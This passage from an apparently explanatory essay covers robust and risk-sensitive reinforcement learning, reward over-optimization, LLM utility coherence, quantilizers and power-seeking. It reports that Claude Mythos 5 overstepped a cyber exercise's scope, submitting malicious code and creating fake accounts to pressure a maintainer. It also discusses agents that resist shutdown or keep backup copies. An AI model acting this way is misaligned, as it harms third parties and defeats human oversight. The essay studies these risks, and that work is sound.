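V(*s*) = max over *a* of min over P in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′) · V(*s*′) }

Here γ is the weight on later rewards. The set is rectangular because each step has its own worst case, and this prevents the reversals seen with Ellsberg's urn.

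Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst α share of outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(ℓ) dℓ

F⁻¹(ℓ) is the reward that a share ℓ of outcomes fall below. When α = 1, the measure is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Patel and Chapman (2026), in *Risk-Aware Control of Systems with Quasi-Cone-Bounded Nonlinearities*, present the measure as a way to tune a design between an average that misses rare dangers and a worst case that may be too pessimistic.

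Exponential risk-sensitive reward applies the formula for multiplier preferences to the total reward R of an episode:

V = −θ · log E[exp(−R/θ)]

As before, a smaller θ means more caution.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short ledge or a long detour. Crossing the ledge takes five steps, and the robot has an estimated 1% chance of slipping off at each. Crossing earns 100 and falling earns nothing. The detour always earns 90.

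| Objective | Value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 95.1 | Ledge |
| Distributionally robust, with no outcome more than three times as likely as estimated | 85.3 | Detour |
| Robust Markov decision process, with a slip chance of up to 3% at each step | 85.9 | Detour |
| CVaR, worst 10% of outcomes | 51.0 | Detour |
| Exponential, θ = 50 | 86.4 | Detour |

The cautious robot gives up about 5 points per trip if the estimate is right, but gains about 4 if the chance of slipping is really 3%.

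Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent earns 100 nine times out of ten whatever it does. The remaining one time in ten, it must choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the agent judges plans in advance by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes, gambling is worth 50 and taking the sure reward is worth 40, so it plans to gamble. If it applies the same rule again when the choice arrives, the gamble is worth nothing, so it takes the 40. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) explains that designers can avoid such reversals by giving the agent extra memory, which lets it follow the original plan. This memory makes the problem larger and harder to solve.

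### Poles of the wrong length

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) tested the exponential objective on a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. They trained small neural networks for 2,000 episodes with a pole of length 0.5, then tested them with poles of length 0.2 to 0.8. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and recorded the average reward and the CVaR.

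With the original pole, the ordinary and cautious agents had similar average rewards. With one learning algorithm, the ordinary agent's worst results deteriorated quickly as the pole's length moved away from 0.5, while the cautious agent stayed stable over a wider range. With a second algorithm, the cautious agent was again much more robust, and the ordinary agent needed 5,000 training episodes to perform about as well as the cautious one after 2,000. On a harder task, swinging up a double pendulum, the cautious agent trained with the second algorithm kept its advantage only for small changes in length.

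Caution therefore did little or no harm to performance here. But an agent that *favoured* variation also became somewhat more robust, so part of the benefit may come from easier learning rather than caution. Noorani and colleagues chose the learning rates by looking at the learning curves, which makes the comparison less exact.

### Randomness as a hedge

A simpler change to training also provides some robustness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably:

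maximize E[Σ { *r*(*s*, *a*) + η · H(π(·|*s*)) }]

H is the entropy of the policy π in state *s*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and η is the weight on the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective equals the worst-case reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. For altered transitions, they proved the weaker result that maximizing the objective raises a guaranteed minimum on worst-case performance, provided the agent trains on a pessimistic version of the reward. This guarantee covers a larger set of changes when the policy's entropy is higher.

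In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the displacement of the hole that harmed each policy most. The ordinary agent always used the same route, while the maximum-entropy agent used many, much as some plants produce seeds that germinate in different years. When the displacement was small, both agents succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

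*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) later showed limits to this kind of hedge. It proved that no entropy bonus can solve the problem of altered transitions exactly. If every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions cannot affect the total, so a correct adjustment for robustness has to be zero. An entropy bonus depends only on the policy and the original transitions, so it would have to be zero for all other rewards too. The paper also proved that for any weight on the bonus there are tasks in which it lowers CVaR by an arbitrarily large amount, because it does not favour outcomes with little variation.

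Ashlag and colleagues then compared the usual bonus with one for visiting many different states. For each bonus, they used the largest weight that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5%, and they trained each kind of agent with 25 random seeds. When a large wall blocked part of a maze, or stood between a robot arm and its goal, agents with the bonus for varied states succeeded much more often. When small obstacles were scattered through the maze, agents with the usual bonus did slightly better. Estimating how varied the visited states are takes many trial runs, and with only four runs per estimate, the advantage of the bonus for varied states was no longer clear.

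Using too few runs made the agents less robust but hardly changed their performance in the original environment. A developer who looks only at training performance cannot see this difference, and it cannot affect selection based on that performance.

Randomness is harmful where a task requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. In a good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In a bad state, every action loses 1. An agent that maximizes reward alone chooses the good state. With an entropy weight of 1, acting completely at random in the bad state adds 0.69, while keeping to the good actions in the good state adds −1.61. The good state is then worth about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3, so the agent chooses the bad state.

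Zhang and colleagues compared a leading maximum-entropy algorithm with a leading conventional one on six tasks. The maximum-entropy algorithm did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three standard benchmarks. The algorithms also differ in other ways, but the vehicle and quadrotor controllers improved when the researchers switched off the entropy bonus wherever it distorted the value of actions. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a milder warning. It found that a larger bonus improved tolerance of noisy measurements up to a point in two simulated systems, but that further increases reduced it in one of them.

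### How true quality rises and then falls

Training language models introduces a different kind of model error, because developers have to estimate the reward itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model, which is the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

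In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized too far against a learned reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized answers against a small model and scored the results with the gold one. At first both scores rose. With further optimization, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, a pattern called reward over-optimization.

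Let *d* be the square root of the relative entropy between the optimized policy and the original one. One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

gold score = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the relative entropy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the fall was more gradual. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

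The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. If the small model's errors were independent of true quality and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's score but never fall. The fall requires a different kind of error, such as high scores for answers unlike any in the training data.

More comparisons delay the fall, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *N* random answers is at most about σ√(2 log *N*) better than average. A policy whose relative entropy from the original is at most *K* faces a similar limit of σ√(2*K*). The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional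 to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more units of relative entropy. Developers would need about a trillion comparisons to double the gain they get from 1,000.

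### Staying close to a reference model

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

maximize E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here *y* is an answer, KL is relative entropy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

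Suppose the reference model gives one strange answer for every million ordinary ones, and the reward model wrongly scores the strange answer at 10, while ordinary answers score 5. With β = 1, the optimized policy gives about 150 strange answers per million ordinary ones. With β = 0.25, it gives about 485 strange answers for every ordinary one. The penalty thus hedges against errors in the reward model, but it relies on the reference model rarely producing the answers that the reward model overrates.

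Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared this penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, and another model judged the summaries. At the learning rate that suited the penalty, models trained with the entropy bonus over-optimized at the sizes tested. At lower rates, every 2.8-billion-parameter model with the bonus still failed to beat its starting point. The 1-billion-parameter model improved, but did equally well without the bonus. Training with the penalty remained stable. Each setting was run only once, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

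This is consistent with Eysenbach and Levine's proof that entropy protects against altered rewards, because the proof covers only a particular set of alterations. Noorani and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a policy that chooses completely at random. Such a policy may still find useful routes through a maze by chance, but it produces gibberish in language, so staying close to it offers little protection there.

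In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model. It worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful if the developer knows when to stop, but it does not correct the reward model.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common ways of combining the models' scores are versions of the exponential formula, applied to the spread of scores for a single answer. A very large θ gives the mean score, and a θ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus variance/(2θ).

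Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspicious answer at 10 and two score it at 0, while all ten score an ordinary answer at 7.

| Rule | Suspicious answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 7 |
| Exponential, θ = 5 | 5.9 | 7 |
| Mean minus variance/(2θ), θ = 5 | 6.2 | 7 |
| Exponential, θ = 1 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Mean minus variance/(2θ), θ = 1 | −0.9 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 7 |

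Averaging picks the suspicious answer, and every other rule picks the ordinary one. The variance rule with θ = 1 values the suspicious answer below the lowest score any model gave it. No weighted average of the ten scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because a handful of reward models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution.

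Their paper is theoretical, but it reviews experiments by Coste and colleagues in which pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles work better when their members start to differ in the first stage of training rather than the last. Even these ensembles do not eliminate the problem, because their members share some mistakes. For example, if all ten models had scored the suspicious answer at 10, every rule in the table would have picked it.

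### Where the protection ends

The designer of a robust agent has to decide which errors it should guard against. In the ledge example, a robot that allows for a slip chance of up to 2% at each step values the ledge at 90.4 and still takes it. If the true chance is 3%, the robust objective has not helped. The exponential objective has no such cutoff, but its guarantee weakens as conditions change. If the change shifts the distribution of whole episodes by a relative entropy of ε, the average reward is at least V − θε, and this bound soon becomes too low to be useful as ε grows.

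Protection against one kind of error may also do nothing about another. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents two training methods that worked well when people's preferences shifted after training, but leaves the exploitation of reward errors to future work. A limit on relative entropy restricts how far a policy moves from a reference model, regardless of how harmful the change is. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a policy can raise that to 30% while using less than 0.8 nats of relative entropy. The gains in Aouad and colleagues' experiments would justify a limit several times that size.

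Widening the set can make the robot too cautious. Suppose the designer allows for a 10% chance of an accident at every step, including each of the detour's 20 steps. The ledge is then worth 59 and the detour 11. If the robot can earn 60 by staying where it is and leaving the parcel to someone else, it will never make a delivery, although the ledge is really worth 95. An ensemble that uses the lowest score can also be too cautious, since a low score from one faulty member can rule out a good answer.

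Data can help to set the width of the uncertainty set. Aouad and colleagues' formula ties the limit on relative entropy to the number of comparisons, much as Hansen and Sargent guard only against models that the evidence has not ruled out. But the formula also depends on how many of the answers to a new question the earlier comparisons cover, and developers may not know this for the unfamiliar questions where they most need protection.

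## Whether trained AI systems act as unified maximizers

Most language models in use come from training that mainly rewards average performance, and from competition between companies for users. If these pressures produce unified maximizers, one utility function should describe a model's choices, and the model's failures should look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal rather than scattered mistakes. Researchers have tested both predictions.

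### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers repeated each comparison in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

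They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best matched the choices:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. The larger the model, the more accurately its fitted utilities predicted choices held back for testing.

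Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that flipped a coin for every pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models had them in less than 1%. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 circular ones, and a single one was enough to make the taxi passenger lose money.

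In the more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the probability of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, scored 93.6%. The test was easier in one respect, because each model had a separate ranking for each of four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies), so it did not check whether a single scale could compare an animal with a policy.

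### What a good fit can hide

A utility function can fit a model's choices without being a goal inside the model. Suppose a model contains two opposite rankings and picks one at random for each answer, choosing the first 80% of the time. Its majority choice always follows the first ranking. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score compares the fitted utilities with majority choices, so one utility function would get a perfect score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several underlying rankings predict models' choices better than a single ranking does. Those choices included which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice.

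Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear predictors (probes) to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This shows that the information is present, but a probe can find information that a model does not use to make decisions.

Behaviour is a better test of whether a model uses its utilities. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many options, but the utility function still doesn't explain a large share of the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments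 and also found a gap between utilities and behaviour.

The fitted preferences are easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open-ended answers that maximized its utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

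One result points away from coherence. When models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, larger models increasingly followed a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. Suppose a model divides a sum due in *n* months by 1 + 0.05*n*. It takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, which it values at $938. If both dates are five years further away, it values the sums at $250 and $326, so it plans to wait for the $1,500. But if it applies the curve afresh when the $1,000 comes due, it will take the $1,000, which violates dynamic consistency. Mazeika and colleagues stress that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. They left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

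### Wording, order and format

Fitted utilities mean less if they depend on how someone asks the question. *Style over Story* (2025) reviews studies in which small changes in wording or in the order of material substantially altered models' answers. In one, by Shu and colleagues, irrelevant changes to the prompt shifted the results of personality questionnaires.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, at least in these two models from one company. It is weaker evidence about close choices, because a correlation across many outcomes can stay high even when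 neighbouring outcomes swap ranks.

The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they must pick a letter, and they support this by showing that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much more accurate. But a small bias towards one letter would also decide only the close choices, and averaging would cancel it, so the improvement fits both explanations. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how question formats affect the gap between stated and revealed preferences, used the more direct method of letting models answer that they preferred both options equally or could not decide.

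### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. They split a model's errors into bias and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for simple rules. Here, though, the variance comes from running one trained model many times on the same task, not from training it on different samples. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance:

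error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance)

The sums cover all the questions in a set. A model that always gives the same wrong answers scores 0, and one whose errors come only from variation in its answers scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems graded by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high.

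The clearest finding was that errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because difficult questions take longer, the researchers divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although it was about as accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters) were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more scattered, but this trend was noisy, and Llama 3 models did not follow it on the general-knowledge test. Reasoning length predicted how scattered the errors were better than model size did.

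Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. An advantage of this experiment is that the objective was known exactly. However, the networks were trained to copy recorded steps, whereas reinforcement learning would have rewarded them for reaching the lowest point.

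### What the variance share measures

Trends in error-incoherence are easy to misread because, for a single software test, the measure equals the model's pass rate. If a model passes the test in a fraction *p* of its runs, then on the measure Hägele and colleagues used for coding, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*.

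| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that starts to solve a problem it used to fail every time therefore becomes more "incoherent". Multiple-choice questions can have a similar effect, which may explain part of the rise in incoherence on the hardest questions. It cannot explain why longer answers to the same questions varied more than shorter ones, since both were about equally accurate.

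On easy questions, a large model may make the same few errors every time. Some of these could be mistakes in the answer key, which the analysis assumes is correct.

### Whether variance will shrink

One objection is that further training may remove the scatter and leave the bias. Hägele and colleagues partly accept this. They divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, the second part will dominate as capability increases, because variance and the first part will go to zero. They believe none of their tasks had a badly specified objective, so we cannot tell from their results how large the second part would be.

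Variance can also fall while its share of the error rises. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, variance's share doubles from 25% to 50%.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. If an error is half bias and half variance, averaging ten answers cuts the variance share from 50% to 9%. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced the variance share slightly, except in Sonnet 4. They point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo its actions and try again, so averaging is less useful there.

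They also argue that systems that act as optimizers of a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so training is unlikely to produce one without considerable effort. But systems that write working code are also rare among all possible systems, and training produces those. Progress on long tasks suggests that models are getting better at avoiding or correcting mistakes. AI systems complete some sixteen-hour software tasks about half the time. If such a task takes 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, that success rate requires fewer than one uncorrected mistake per 1,400 steps.

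Even if models' wrong answers continue to vary, that variation is not evidence that selection favoured hedging. Unlike a plant that keeps some seeds dormant, a model gains no protection by giving different wrong answers to a science question. Some of the variation also comes from a randomness setting that developers choose when they run the model.

Variation between attempts could help when someone can check the results. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, ten attempts will include a solution 97% of the time, while a model that repeats the same failed attempt never will solve it. To show that selection favoured this variation, researchers would have to find that training or developers kept models because their attempts varied.

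### An attack the model called harmful

Failures can be purposeful even when they are rare. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

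Variation between runs is weak evidence of how goal-directed the model is within a run. If the 43 runs count as repeats of one task, and going out of scope counts as the error, 79% of the error is variance between runs. But inventing several people to push through a piece of code is a sustained plan, and an attack that happens in one run out of five can do as much damage as one that happens every time.

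*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

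A single utility function could still fit both the attacks and the answers, because the model might call an action harmful but give more weight to finishing the task. The behaviour also fits shard theory, in which different contexts activate different influences. A long technical task might activate persistence, while a direct question about harm might activate moral judgement. The two explanations lead to different predictions about new situations, but this incident alone is not enough to tell which is right. Either way, a model's answers about an action are a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a task.

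In September 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

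## Whether robust agents are safer or still seek power

The main safety argument for cautious agents is that many harmful plans are extreme, so an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour, or accepts a good result instead of searching for the best one, should choose fewer of them. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve data from a simulated network, it invented several people to get malicious code into a stranger's software, which a human tester would almost never do. The main counterargument is that an agent can also be cautious about its own survival, and backup copies, reserves and protection from shutdown all make it more robust.

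### Sampling from the best of a baseline

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed a cautious agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, which is a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as how often people take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the baseline's probability, and picks at random from those actions. With a human baseline and *q* = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best 10% of what a person might do.

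The kept actions have a total probability of *q* under the baseline, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to bring the total to 1. Every other action gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever remains. For any action *a*, therefore,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

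Σ Q(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ D(*a*) · *c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. The designers need to know only that the baseline rarely takes harmful actions, not which actions are harmful.

Suppose the baseline is a human trader whose ordinary trades score from 0 to 100. One time in 10,000, the trader does something that crashes the market, and the agent's utility function wrongly scores it 1,000.

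| Agent | Average score of ordinary trades | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the trader (*q* = 1) | 50 | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% |
| Maximizer | n/a | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first reductions in *q*. Lowering it further, from 0.1 to 0.01, adds less than five points and makes a crash ten times as likely.

A limit on relative entropy protects less well against single bad actions than quantilization does. If the baseline gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer gives it at most 10% of the time. The quantilizer's relative entropy from the baseline is at most 2.3 nats, but another policy within that limit could give the dangerous answer 64% of the time.

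### Where the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the quantilizer as a worst-case planner. In this model, an action's true value is its stated reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out. The agent's only information about the hidden part is that it is not too bad on average under the baseline. If the hidden part has a known upper limit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee.

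Without that limit, the guarantee no longer holds. A baseline might look harmless on average because a few terrible actions balance a few wonderful ones. A quantilizer could keep the terrible ones and drop the rest, so only exact imitation is safe. If the hidden harms are limited but the hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full maximization gives the best guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopper earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true objective in all three games. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee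 applied.

The limit also weakens over a series of choices, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a plan has ten steps and a person would independently take each one with a probability of one in ten, the chance of the person carrying out the whole plan is one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could carry it out every time, if each step ranks highest when its turn comes. Choosing among whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

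Competition might remove quantilizers even if they work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much, because the limit applies to all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent plans, citing a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents trained on short-term results and approval of their actions avoided multi-step cheating strategies. The claim about performance is a forecast, but competition is a real problem for any safeguard that makes an agent less useful.

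### An agent that avoids the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to act cautiously because its models of the world may be wrong. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It applies the maxmin rule to these whole models of the world, following the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest.

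Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. Before each action, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. When the models disagree strongly, the worst case is usually poor, so the agent defers more often.

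Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. The proof imagines a "doomsday" model that agrees with the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday model in its set, and so expects nothing from any plan that causes the event. The chance that the agent ever causes it without the mentor is at most

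(1 − β)/(*c* · *w*)

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the doomsday model's initial probability relative to it. If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise the probability of the true model and make the requirement easier to meet.

The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less. These results require the true model to be among those the agent considers, and the event to be simple enough for its models to detect. Running the full agent with a rich set of models is computationally intractable.

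A sufficiently pessimistic agent expects no reward from disabling its off switch if nobody has ever done so. It might also have a model in which being switched off is a disaster, but if every option has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor decide. This protection ends once there is a precedent, for example if the mentor disables the switch for maintenance. The agent is equally wary of good events that have never happened, such as the first cure for a disease, and would leave them to the mentor.

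### Satisficers that become maximizers

A satisficer that can modify itself may be less safe than it seems, even though an agent that needs only nine paperclips has no obvious use for the rest of the planet. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such a satisficer can easily meet its standard by turning itself into a maximizer. By the satisficer's own measure, a maximizer does at least as well in expectation, so if any plan is good enough, this one is too.

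A commenter gave an example where becoming a maximizer is the only way to succeed. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. Sally knows she would accept the 9, which gives her an average of 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for 10 and average exactly 9.

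Sally could also have avoided the problem by judging whole strategies and planning to refuse the 9. Armstrong allows another exception, where other agents punish maximizers. Such punishment might not be rare, since people may well shut down a system they find rewriting itself.

His argument shows that a satisficer could meet the standard by becoming a maximizer, but not that it would. Several options may meet the standard, and the definition doesn't specify which one the agent picks. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its safety depends on its search order. MIRI answers that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people would hand a task to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000.

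### Why options help almost any goal

Money, spare hardware and freedom to act are useful for almost any goal, and especially to an agent that prepares for the worst. Suppose losing a server would cost an agent 100 and a backup costs 5. The backup isn't worth buying if the agent puts the chance of a loss at 2%, but it is if the agent guards against a chance of up to 20%. A backup copy that survives a hardware failure could also survive an attempt by the operators to delete the system.

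Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the general claim precise for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to achieve many different goals from there:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

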